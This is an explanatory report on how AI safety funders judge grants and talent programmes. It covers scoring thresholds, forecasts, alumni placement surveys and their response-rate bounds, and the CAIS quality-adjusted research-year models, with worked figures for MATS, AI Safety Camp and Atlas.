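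**Audience and demand.** The organisers need both engineers willing to leave well-paid jobs and employers willing to hire them afterwards. A waiting list of students would not show that experienced engineers want to come. Commitments from three AI companies to interview the programme's graduates would be better evidence of demand from employers than a survey in which companies said they value security.

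The fellowship costs $30,000 per participant, a figure that is easy to compare with other programmes but can mislead. If eight of the 20 fellows take AI security jobs and six of them would have done so anyway, the funder has paid $300,000 for each additional engineer. A fellowship of the same size that costs twice as much per participant but changes four careers would be equally good value.

**Possible harm.** In its governance call, Coefficient wanted applicants to identify the most serious risks instead of listing every conceivable one. It also considered demands on other people, such as collaborators' time. For example, a security fellowship that needs six senior specialists as mentors may take them away from protecting real systems. The fellowship could also teach someone how to steal a model.

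Judgements about people matter for technical grants too. The 80,000 Hours guide describes grantmaking across AI safety as judging both the project and the people. But a reviewer who has never met the two researchers can still find a flaw in their experiment. The case for the fellowship depends much more on what the grantmaker believes about the organisers, and a grantmaker who already knows them has more evidence. This favours well-connected applicants even if nobody intends it to.

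### Back-of-the-envelope calculations

Some funders try to make such judgements more rigorous with a back-of-the-envelope calculation, a short, explicit estimate of a grant's benefit and cost based on a few guessed quantities. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* explains the method mainly for global health, where the funder has developed it furthest. The funder measures benefit in units, each equal to the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and values a year of healthy life at about 100,000 units.

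The worked example is a $350,000 grant to a team developing a cheap scanner for lead in paint. The scanner does good only if official bodies confirm its accuracy and regulators in affected countries use it and then succeed in reducing the lead in paint. Coefficient estimated the probability of each step under several scenarios. Multiplying its best guesses gave an expected reduction of 0.16% in the world's total harm from lead. That is about 23,000 years of healthy life, or 2.3 billion units, which works out to roughly 6,500 units per dollar of the grant.

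Coefficient compares this return with its funding bar, the lowest return it will normally accept. The bar is currently about 2,000 per dollar, which means $50 buys a year of healthy life. The scanner grant would clear the bar even if its estimated return were three times too high. A project with a 10% chance of returning 30,000 per dollar would also clear it, because its expected return is 3,000. The bar rises when Coefficient finds better opportunities and falls when it has more money to give, so a proposal can fail one year and pass the next even if its merits stay the same.

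Grantmakers in AI safety rely on such calculations much less. According to 80,000 Hours, they mostly combine rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They may still calculate part of a problem, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to pass. Coefficient says it may skip a full analysis when a grant is very small or hard to model.

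The invented fellowship is hard to model. To return 2,000 units per dollar, a $600,000 grant has to produce benefits equal to 12,000 years of healthy life. If it adds two engineers to the field, each must account for 6,000 of those years. To check that, a grantmaker would need to know the probability of an AI catastrophe, the number of lives at stake, and how much one more engineer reduces the danger. A grantmaker assessing work on lead at least has measurements of exposure and illness. Some evaluators avoid converting benefits into lives by comparing programmes in years of research.

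### Predictions made before the money is spent

A grantmaker can also write down what they expect to happen, with probabilities. Longview Philanthropy, one of the larger advisers to AI safety donors, says it includes quantitative predictions about key outcomes when it recommends a grant. For the fellowship, a grantmaker might record a 90% chance that all 20 places fill, a 60% chance that at least five fellows work in AI security a year later, and a 10% chance that one of the fellows founds a new organisation.

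The record makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. If only two fellows find jobs, the grantmaker can't easily claim that the real aim was to build a network. One prediction reveals little about anyone's judgement, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen 40% of the time. Out of a hundred such predictions, about 60 should come true. If only 35 do, the grantmaker has been too optimistic and should lower their estimate of the next proposal's chances accordingly.

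Predictions of this kind can't measure counterfactual impact. The funder also learns nothing about the applications it rejects unless it makes predictions about them too and tracks what happens. It could predict very accurately how its funded projects will turn out while regularly turning down better ones.

### A score that depended on the budget

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund explained to donors how it evaluated applications. One fund manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average score was above a threshold. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263, with an average grant of about $34,600.

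That threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023. It then rose to 2.9 because donations had fallen while the number and quality of applications had increased.

The fund ranked six months of real applications, sampled some at each level of funding, and combined them into fictional examples to show donors what extra money would fund.

| Money raised over six months | Examples the fund would add at that level |
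|---|---|
| $100,000 | A year's stipend for a highly recommended computer scientist to study how advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Four months' support for a physics student moving into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | A Spanish translation of a series of essays on AI ($15,000); conference places for 10 to 20 materials engineers ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | A workshop on project management for staff of related organisations ($10,000) |
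| $10 million | Travel for a student to present a paper that the fund managers did not think was very important ($2,000) |

The first two levels contain only support for individuals. Translations, conference places and workshops appear once the fund has $5 million or more. Managers may have found it easier to back a promising person than a service for a group, but the list is too short to establish this. The conference places did not rank high even though they would have cost only $750 to $1,500 per engineer.

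The scores were also less exact than they look. Managers mainly tried to judge whether an application would pass the threshold, not how much good it would do per dollar, and they took less care over clear cases. The fund warned applicants not to copy the higher-ranked examples, because much depended on how well a person suited a project, and the short descriptions left that out.

### The dispute over informal judgement

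After an AI policy advocacy group ran out of money and stopped operating, its head published a series of forum posts in 2025 about why funders had turned the group down. The last post argued that the main AI safety funders evaluate grants informally and subjectively, and apply no formal criteria to most applications for governance work.

The author had spent five years helping about 30 American counties choose between homelessness services. A typical scoring sheet gave a housing project up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and the results were public. The author wanted AI safety funders to adopt a similar system, but to let grantmakers overrule the total score after writing down their reasons.

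The main evidence is a set of rejection letters. Open Philanthropy wrote that the group's counterfactual impact did not clear an "especially high bar" for political advocacy, and that it doubted the group's political skills. It gave no scores and did not say where the bar was. Longview wrote only that it had found more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. A research organisation and an experienced public advocate had also struggled to learn why Open Philanthropy would not give them more, or any, support. A review of grantmakers' careers at five funders found nobody working on AI safety who had grantmaking experience at a traditional foundation.

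Applicants often can't tell from the letters what would have changed the decision. The letters also don't show how the funders reached it, since a careful internal analysis can end in a vague letter. Open Philanthropy had published the six considerations in its governance call, as the author acknowledged, and its letter touched on some of them, but it had not published how it weighed them. The letters don't show that the decision was wrong, either. The author had an obvious stake in the matter and offered no evidence that funders with scoring sheets choose better projects than funders without them.

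Homelessness services are also easier to score than policy work. An evaluator can count apartments and visit them to see if the beds are clean. Scoring an advocacy group by its number of meetings with politicians would reward groups that hold many pointless ones. The author therefore added a score for the quality of the meetings, which is reasonable but brings back some of the judgement that the scoring sheet was supposed to limit. The author also argued that funders get too little feedback in AI governance to learn from experience. If so, funders also have little evidence for deciding how many points to give each criterion.

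One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund replied that no functioning fund anywhere has formal criteria, but NIH publishes lists of its criteria. The manager's better argument was that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles, so a project that one of them undervalues may appeal to another. But the fund already gave every application a score from −5 to +5. If its projects were similar enough for one overall score, managers could also have scored, say, the applicant, the plan and the risk of harm separately, without agreeing on the weights.

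Another manager once suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms", where averting one means reducing the probability of catastrophe by one in a million, but later concluded that such estimates are too hard to get right and that funders mostly have to rely on qualitative guesses. The author replied that even a rough order of magnitude would help to compare two grants. That may be true when the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but they help little if each could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

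### Finding projects instead of ranking them

Grantmakers also say that ranking applications is only part of their work. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that most activities the funder would like to support attract no promising applications. One of Coefficient's technical grantmakers has written that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, by drafting calls, suggesting research topics to scientists or encouraging applicants to be more ambitious.

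In a field-building case described by 80,000 Hours, Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, noticed that fellowships had a good record and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, start one for practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. Hazell helped to design the project he was judging, which makes it difficult to score impartially and gives a funder more reason to have someone else examine the plan.

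Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, points to the early history of MATS. Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project by some Stanford-affiliated students. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. A scoring sheet that weighted track record heavily would probably have ranked it low. But Berger chose the example because it succeeded. To know whether informal judgement outperforms a scoring sheet, one would also need to look at the student projects that seemed equally promising but failed.

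The strongest evidence about grantmakers concerns how few of them there are. A former Coefficient grantmaker recalls that the funder rejected plausible proposals, or left them waiting too long, because nobody had time to investigate them. According to 80,000 Hours, a single call for proposals can bring in 500 projects. FAR.AI, which has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to researchers, says on its *Grantmaking* page that it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong record, "due to limited evaluation capacity". This saves time, but it means nobody assesses the work of researchers whom the experts don't know.

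A funder that decides slowly can also lose the chance to make a grant. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory and had other job offers. Coefficient's seed money let them start an organisation, and she thinks a slower process would probably have lost them.

The shortage of people to investigate grants may get worse. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give away $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies have gone public. If 2% went to AI safety, there would be $740 million to $2 billion in grants to investigate each year. Funders have begun to train newcomers to do this work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a fellowship with Coefficient's technical team, which made more than $150 million in grants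 in 2025. Fellows help to lead investigations and design new projects.

The 2025 series argues that funders short of staff should hire more, and that scoring sheets would cost little. It estimates that a funder giving $100 million a year could spend about $600,000 on designing and explaining the sheets, which is around 5% of a normal administrative budget and would pay for a couple of full-time employees. That is a small sum for such a funder, but the same two people might otherwise investigate tens of millions of dollars in grants.

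Two grantmakers could run a less expensive trial by independently scoring the same 30 applications on the six considerations that Coefficient has already published. If their scores differed widely, many applicants' outcomes would depend on who read their proposals. If the scores were close, the funder could share them with applicants at almost no extra cost. Neither side in the dispute has published such a comparison.

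## Counting placements, publications and remembered influences

After a programme ends, a grantmaker can look at what happened to the participants. Talent programmes usually report some mix of attendance, completion, satisfaction, jobs, publications and new organisations. Attendance is the easiest to count but the least informative. Jobs, publications and new organisations are closer to what the funder wants, but none alone shows counterfactual impact.

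### From attendance to new organisations

Kairos reports that its Pathfinder programme grew from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. It also expected to accept well over 500 people in one round of SPAR, its mentorship programme. These figures show that people want the programmes and that Kairos can run them at that size, but they don't measure whether participants went on to work in AI safety.

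If most people abandon a course, it can't have taught them much, so a high completion rate rules out one kind of failure. Completion rates are less informative for selective fellowships, where almost everyone stays. In 2024 MATS ran a four-month extension for 36 fellows who wanted to continue their projects. Nobody dropped out, but three of the 18 fellows MATS heard from five months later had no paid work.

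The fellows were also very happy with the extension, and many called it one of their best professional experiences. Participants can judge whether a mentor was helpful or an office was pleasant, but they may misjudge how much they have learned. An article on NextBillion, a website about business and development, describes an advice service for farmers that had more "promoters" than "detractors" among its users. But a randomised trial found that the service had not improved their knowledge of good farming practices.

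A placement rate depends on what counts as a placement. MATS reported that 11 of the 18 fellows (61%) were working full time on AI safety, but six of the 18 were independent researchers and four were doing PhDs. Independent researchers often live on short grants from the funders that pay for fellowships, so a funder that counts them as placements is partly measuring its own spending. Most fellows had wanted to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so.

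Some programmes don't define the jobs they count. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 talent programmes, found that BlueDot advertised that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without explaining what made a role impactful. The Talos Fellowship gave its 70% figure as 58 of 83 alumni, which a funder can at least check. Kairos counted around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, which would be 8% of 1,000 participants but only 2% of 4,000. Even an exact placement rate doesn't show whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

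**Publications.** An evaluator can check publications without relying on anyone's memory, but the count also depends on definitions. MATS reported that 75% of the extension's fellows had published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. It also reported that 57% had peer-reviewed papers, but in one place this was a percentage of those who had published and in another a percentage of the whole cohort. That would be about 15 fellows by the first description and about 20 by the second.

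Counting publications also misses useful work that nobody publishes, such as confidential policy advice, and gives a forgotten paper the same weight as an important one. Counting citations partly corrects the second problem. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS reported more than 200 papers with over 12,300 citations, or about 60 per paper, but a few famous papers could account for most of the citations.

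A first publication after a programme doesn't prove that the programme caused it. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) traced 101 people who had attended the camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. It found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before, excluding papers from the camp projects themselves. Removing those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left only eight whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

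Founding an organisation is rarer than finding a job, and can create jobs for other people. MATS reports that 10% of those who graduated before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. Counting founders gives MATS the same credit for each one, but the founders disagree about how much it deserves. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which also does AI safety research, thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS probably brought it forward by more than a year.

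It also gives an organisation with three founders three times the weight of one with a single founder. The numbers are also small. The 2024 extension led to one new organisation, Decode Research, so one person's decision determined whether the extension had any success on this measure.

### What people in the field remember

In 2020 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also surveyed people with promising careers about what had influenced them. To choose whom to invite, it asked advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields to recommend people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable. As a rough test, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being barred from the field. Some advisers worked at organisations that the survey covered. Of the 242 people invited, 217 took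 the survey.

Respondents answered the main question before seeing a list of possible answers. They listed anything since their early teens that had raised their expected positive impact above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, then chose the four most important items. Open Phil sorted the 867 answers by hand and found that 45–50% clearly related to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, or to neighbouring communities. The rest included supportive families and an altruistic nature.

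Later in the survey, respondents rated 34 named influences, and the rankings changed. Local groups, including student groups, came first or tied for first in the unprompted answers but fourth or seventh in the prompted ones. Open Phil rose from 13th or 15th to first or second. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own position, since it ran the survey and knew who had given each answer. It also checked 50 respondents' answers in detail. About 20% had put an organisation, publication or forum in their top four but later ranked it below one they had left out.

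The funder ran a similar survey in 2023. Asya Bergal reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. Sixty per cent of respondents named, among their top four influences, at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

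| Influence named in the top four, 2023 | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The figure for MATS is low mostly because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22. Bergal also warns that her team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves, and that people may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because Coefficient was asking. Her team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data, but her essay gives the raw percentages.

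Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. In a 2022 survey of its own users, 80,000 Hours found that 61% considered it the effective altruism resource that had most influenced their careers. A year later, only 20% of Coefficient's respondents put 80,000 Hours anywhere in their top four. The surveys asked different questions, but they also sampled different groups, and an organisation's users will include many people it has influenced.

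Still, a quarter of respondents named university groups without a prompt, which would be odd if the groups had no effect. The 2020 results also led the funder to think that programmes differ less in impact than its staff had expected. The best of the 34 influences scored only about 40 times as high as the worst, and none received more than 10% of the total. Staff had thought that a few programmes might have more than 100 times the impact of others. The scores don't account for what each influence cost.

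### People who were reached but never entered

A funder deciding whether to pay for another university group needs to know how many of the students it reaches will enter the field. Coefficient's surveys instead give the share of people in or near the field who remember a group. That share would be 25% whether the groups behind those 82 answers had reached 1,000 students or 50,000. If they had reached 1,000, at least 8% of the students would have ended up in or near the field. If they had reached 50,000, the 82 would be less than 0.2% of the students.

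Surveying more people of the same kind would not help, because the survey would still miss everyone who lost interest or was put off the subject by a clumsy organiser. The average effect in the multiplier argument has to include these people, so an evaluator needs a list of everyone who took part. Fellowships have such lists, so they can at least ask all their alumni what they are doing now.

### What MATS knows about its alumni

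MATS publishes more of this information than most programmes. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, either in a job or independently, and 54% had applied for a job and got past the first interviews. Of the people in this second group who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, which is at most 25 of the 72.

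MATS also asked whether alumni would have produced their publications without the programme, and reported that 78% said "possibly" or "probably" not. Since only 68% of respondents had published alignment research, the 78% presumably refers to those who answered this question. The larger problem is that the figure combines two different answers without showing how many people gave each. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance that the publication would not have happened, and "probably" means 70%. MATS would deserve credit for about 16% of the publications if all of the 78% had said "possibly", and about 55% if all had said "probably".

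Many alumni seem to have been committed to the field already. The stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month, but 30% of respondents said they would have attended without one. They might well have found a way into AI safety research without MATS. Some of the high placement rate may be a selection effect, meaning that it results from who was admitted rather than from what the programme did.

The 1.4% figure for work on AI capabilities, mentioned earlier, was one person out of 72. Two more alumni from the same programmes gave that answer in September 2024, too late for MATS to include them in its statistics. Adding those two would raise the figure to 4%, although other late replies could lower it again.

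MATS has grown a lot since then, so those earlier results are mainly of historical interest. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It gave no response rate, but it reported a total of 446 fellows so far in its call for summer 2026, so roughly 28% seem to have replied. It warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and suggested treating the results as an upper bound on its impact.

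Among the 106 respondents whose results were broken down by cohort, about 77% of those from the older cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with about 36% of those from the two newest. That gap probably reflects how long research takes to publish, so a funder that compared the cohorts too early could wrongly conclude that the programme was getting worse.

The employment figures are harder to use. In the newest cohort, 94% of respondents supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced models. It's hard to believe that nearly everyone fit both descriptions, though some people might have. Across all nine cohorts, the table implies that about 95% worked at safety organisations, whereas the summary gives a range of 50% to "80%+". The summary also ranks professional connections and a stronger CV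 above new skills as benefits of the programme, but in the table skills have the most mentions, with 32, compared with 30 for CVs and 24 for connections.

By the autumn 2026 call, MATS had trained more than 500 researchers. Its current placement rate of 80% for pre-2025 graduates is not directly comparable with the 78% from 2024, because the newer category includes security and the two figures cover different cohorts. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, wrote in a comment on Thomas-Walters's audit that a new impact analysis was under way.

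### The alumni who do not reply

If 46 of a fellowship's 100 alumni answer a survey, and 80% of those 46 have jobs in the field, the programme knows of 37 placements. The true placement rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 37%, if none of the other 54 have such jobs, to 91%, if all of them do. If half do, it is 64%. Reporting 80% for all alumni assumes that people who ignored the survey have jobs in the field at the same rate as those who answered it.

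That assumption may well be wrong. People with new jobs at safety organisations have good news to share and may feel grateful to the programme, so they may be more likely to reply than people who have left the field. But some people with excellent jobs may be too busy to reply. The bias could go either way, though MATS expects it to be favourable.

Estimates of how many people AI Safety Camp led into alignment research depend heavily on how evaluators treat missing replies. Holton and Yagudin surveyed all 249 former participants and received 24 replies. Four people, or 16.7% of those who replied, said the camp had been pivotal in their starting alignment research. If it had been pivotal for nobody else, the rate would be 1.6%. Among the 101 participants whose careers the evaluators traced themselves, the rate was 7.9%, which they considered the most reasonable estimate. Part of the difference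 between 7.9% and 16.7% may come from the definition, since the evaluators were judging careers from outside and the respondents were judging their own.

At the upper end of the camp's proposed budget, $300,000 a year for about 100 participants, each new researcher would cost about $18,000 at the survey's rate, $38,000 at the traced rate and $188,000 at the lowest rate.

An evaluator can trace people's careers without needing them to reply, but still has to find them. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted as working in AI safety, and estimated that about 80% of alumni still did. He called the result directional because he had produced it quickly.

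Clay thinks his profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. He counted only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have moved to another industry have less reason to mention it. One reader noticed that Clay had found 218 MATS alumni when MATS claimed 446, and suspected that many of the missing ones had left the field. The reader added that some senior safety researchers might have removed the fellowship from their profiles to avoid unwanted messages. Clay's 80% matches MATS's own figure, but this is weak support for either because both methods are likely to miss people who left.

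The same arithmetic gives the widest possible range for each set of data:

| Data | Outcomes known for | Reported rate | Possible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni, 2024 | 46% | 78% in alignment or control | 36% to 90% |
| MATS extension, late 2024 | 50% | 61% full time in AI safety | 31% to 81% |
| Clay's profiles, if they cover half of alumni | 50% | 80% in AI safety | 40% to 90% |
| Clay's profiles, if they cover a third | 33% | 80% in AI safety | 27% to 93% |

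The ends of these ranges are unlikely, but the data alone can't rule them out.

Clay's profiles also show that 11.1% of fellows later did another fellowship, and at ERA the figure was 20.2%. Clay thought this looked inefficient, while a reader compared it to students doing several internships. An evaluator has to decide whether a second fellowship counts as working in AI safety. If it does, one programme can raise its placement rate by sending people to another, and both may later take credit for the same person's career.

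A programme could narrow the range by getting more people to reply. If 90 of the 100 alumni in the example had answered and 80% of them had jobs, the true rate would be between 72% and 82%. Open Phil got about 90% of people to respond in 2020 when it paid them $200 for a questionnaire that took perhaps three hours. Many people probably also wanted to help a major funder, so a fellowship might get fewer replies with the same offer. But paying $200 to each of 100 alumni would cost $20,000, less than the stipend and computing budget for one MATS fellow.

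Programmes could also publish the response rate beside the result, which only two of the 17 in Thomas-Walters's audit did. Some universities do this routinely. UMass Amherst's *Student Outcomes* gives a "knowledge rate", the share of graduates whose outcomes the university knows, and the share who found work or further study related to their degree. The University of Michigan School of Information's *2026 MADS Employment Report* (2026) states that the school has outcomes for only 33% of the 150 people who finished its online data science degree in 2025. After the audit appeared, ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, published an assessment that gave its response rate and tried to estimate the outcomes of those who had not replied.

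## Estimating a programme's value in research years

Funders can't use counts of jobs and papers to decide whether a student course is a better buy than a prize for professional researchers, or whether either is better than paying a scientist's salary. They need a single unit for that comparison. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does both research and field-building, commissioned cost-effectiveness models that are the fullest published attempt to put field-building and research funding on the same scale. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four programmes for students, and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers three for professionals.

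### The unit and its weights

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of research (50 weeks of 40 hours) by a scientist of average ability in machine learning, who works today and at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models resist inputs that attackers craft to fool them. Other work counts for more or less than this standard, according to seven weights:

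QARYs per participant = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × K(t) dt

| Symbol | What it measures | Values in the models |
|---|---|---|
| S | Value of an hour's work compared with a research scientist's | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| A | Research ability compared with the average in machine learning | About 0.9 to 1.5 for students; 1 for all professionals |
| L | Research time, as a share of a full working year | 1 for full-time research |
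| R | Relevance of the topic compared with adversarial robustness | From 0 for topics of little use to safety up to 100 |
| P | Productivity compared with the person's own peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| D | Value of research at time t compared with research now | Falls by 20% a year |
| K | Probability that the person still works in AI | Falls over a career |

The integral adds up the product of the last five weights over the 60 years after the programme starts. A programme's benefit is the total for all its participants minus the total they would have produced without it. Its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

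In the modellers' simplest example for students, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates who graduate in two years and then work for 58 years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so S is 0.02. With the programme they work on adversarial robustness, and without it on something with a relevance of zero. All the other weights are 1. Each student therefore produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the programme and none without it. Ten students produce 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the programme changes every participant's topic for life.

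### How the Atlas Fellowship fell from 340 to 4.7

The Atlas Fellowship offered selected high-school students a scholarship and ten days of classes and networking, at a modelled cost of $9 million. The modellers started with the simple example's assumptions and replaced them in stages. The table shows the QARYs per $1 million at each stage for Atlas, a CAIS summer course in machine-learning safety, a student group at a top university, and undergraduate research stipends.

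| Factors included so far | Atlas | Summer course | Student group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real costs and numbers of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Chances of a research career; type of job | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability; relevance of topics | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity; leaving AI; time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The first row implies that Atlas had about 110 students at roughly $80,000 each, and that the stipends went to about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each. The stipends' lower cost per student accounts for a factor of 37 in their final 72-fold advantage over Atlas.

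In the second stage, the modellers replaced the flat 2% chance of becoming a scientist with estimates of how many participants would pursue safety seriously, enter a leading PhD programme and find a research post. A professor counts as ten scientists, so a 1% chance of a professorship adds 0.1 to S, five times as much as the earlier 2% chance. The third stage raised the estimate for Atlas almost ninefold. Most of that increase came from relevance, since the modellers rated Atlas students only 10% above average in ability.

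The final fall is mostly due to discounting for time. At 20% a year, research done eight years from now is worth only 17% as much as research done today. If a high-school student starts research in eight years and continues for 52, the whole career is worth about three quarters of one present-day year, a reduction of about 70-fold. The estimate for Atlas fell by about the same factor. If a professional starts at once and works for 60 years, the career is worth about 4.5 present-day years, a 13-fold reduction, and the estimates for the three professional programmes fell about 14-fold. The estimate for the student group also fell less than the one for Atlas, because some of the group's members were already PhD students.

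### A scientist's salary and a conference social

The professional programmes were a social event, a workshop and a competition, all held at leading machine-learning conferences. The competition was to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers in a model. For comparison, the modellers estimated the value of paying a very good scientist to work on trojans for one year, or a very good PhD student for five.

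| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| PhD student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan detection competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
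| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The modellers estimated that one scientist could do 84 years' worth of research in a year. They assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as the average researcher and that trojans were ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which multiplies to 100. Discounting within the year and productivity slightly below its peak reduce this to 84. If the funder could find only a scientist of average ability, the salary would produce 17 years' worth of research per $1 million instead of 170, and the student group would look eight times better than the salary instead of slightly worse. The funder therefore can't use the model to tell whether recruiting beats research without knowing how good the available researchers are.

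The two costs in this comparison also cover different things. The $500,000 pays for the scientist's research, but the cost of a student programme leaves out the salaries its graduates will need later. Holton and Yagudin estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that supporting a safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. At that rate, the 11.6 years of research in the ten-student example would cost another $930,000, and the programme would produce about 10 QARYs per $1 million instead of 58. If a university or company pays the salaries, the safety funder gets the research free. If the same funder has to pay, a new researcher's project displaces the weakest project it would otherwise have funded, and the funder should subtract that project's value.

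The social's large figure comes from a very small effect on many people. The intermediate results imply about 300 attendees, and the modellers counted anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes. The average attendee counts as 2.2 scientists, because many were professors. In the model, the social raises the relevance of their later research by about 0.053, and a career is worth about 4.3 present-day years after discounting. Multiplying the four numbers gives 150 QARYs. The average rise in relevance would be the same if one or two of the 300 switched permanently from an irrelevant topic to one with a relevance of 10. An evening event might well cause that, or it might change nobody's research. If the true effect were a hundredth as large, the social would produce 290 QARYs per $1 million, fewer than the undergraduate stipends.

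A funder couldn't expand the social much. The modellers thought socials scale far less well than workshops and prizes. They did not conclude that the less cost-effective programmes were a waste of money. About half of the $5,200 went on fixed costs, so a modest rise in wages could leave nothing for the participants.

### Where the weights came from

The best programme in the table looks more than 6,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. Some of that gap is real, because one programme costs about $15 per attendee and another costs $80,000 per student. But the gap is far wider than the 40-fold gap in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, which left out costs.

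Much of the remaining spread comes from guesses. The modellers surveyed practitioners, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent and to reflect the views of CAIS staff. They say most assumptions came "second-hand following a short moment of thought". Atlas's main organisers were too busy to contribute, so the modellers leaned towards optimism where they were very unsure. But they also used recent stipend levels that Atlas was about to cut, which may have made it look too expensive. The student group was a composite of several real ones.

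Relevance is the most uncertain weight. For the trojan competition, the modellers assumed that scientists, professors and PhD students already did half their research on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They assumed that the competition then moved 2% of this research to trojans, which raised the average to 5.15. They call their way of estimating relevance "not a robust method" for such an important number, and recommend comparing participants' research records before and after with those of a control group.

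People who agree on how a programme changes researchers' topics can still disagree about how much those topics matter. A guaranteed move to a topic with a relevance of 10 has the same value as a 1% chance of a move to one with a relevance of 1,000. The modellers concede that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's estimated impact more than a thousandfold. They also modelled a hypothetical prize for work on stopping AI systems from seeking power, with a relevance of 100 and $15,000 less in award money than the trojan competition. It scored 9,900 per $1 million, 25 times the competition's figure, mostly because CAIS considers the topic ten times as relevant as trojans.

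Several readers asked where the numbers came from. One asked why Atlas students would be more able than students on the summer course, and which inputs were CAIS's own opinions and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys. Another could not find the funded scientist's tenfold ability in the published code, where every ability setting was one. A third thought the method was fine for turning someone's intuitions into a decision but gave others little reason to share those intuitions.

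The modellers told the third reader that their guesses about changes in relevance hardly affected the ranking of the professional programmes. Those guesses varied only about twofold between programmes, whereas cost per participant varied about 20-fold and the average seniority weight about sevenfold. The reader replied that it was not obvious why the effects should be so similar, and that the workshop would rank well above the social if each person at the workshop were 100 times as likely to change topic as each person at the social.

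The QARY framework also assigns no value to policy work, including the labour of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, although advocacy and policy came top in the February 2026 poll of field leaders. The modellers suggest setting a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other benefits. A funder would then have to decide, for example, how many research years a new safety law is worth, and the answer could determine whether it funds a policy fellowship or a research fellowship.

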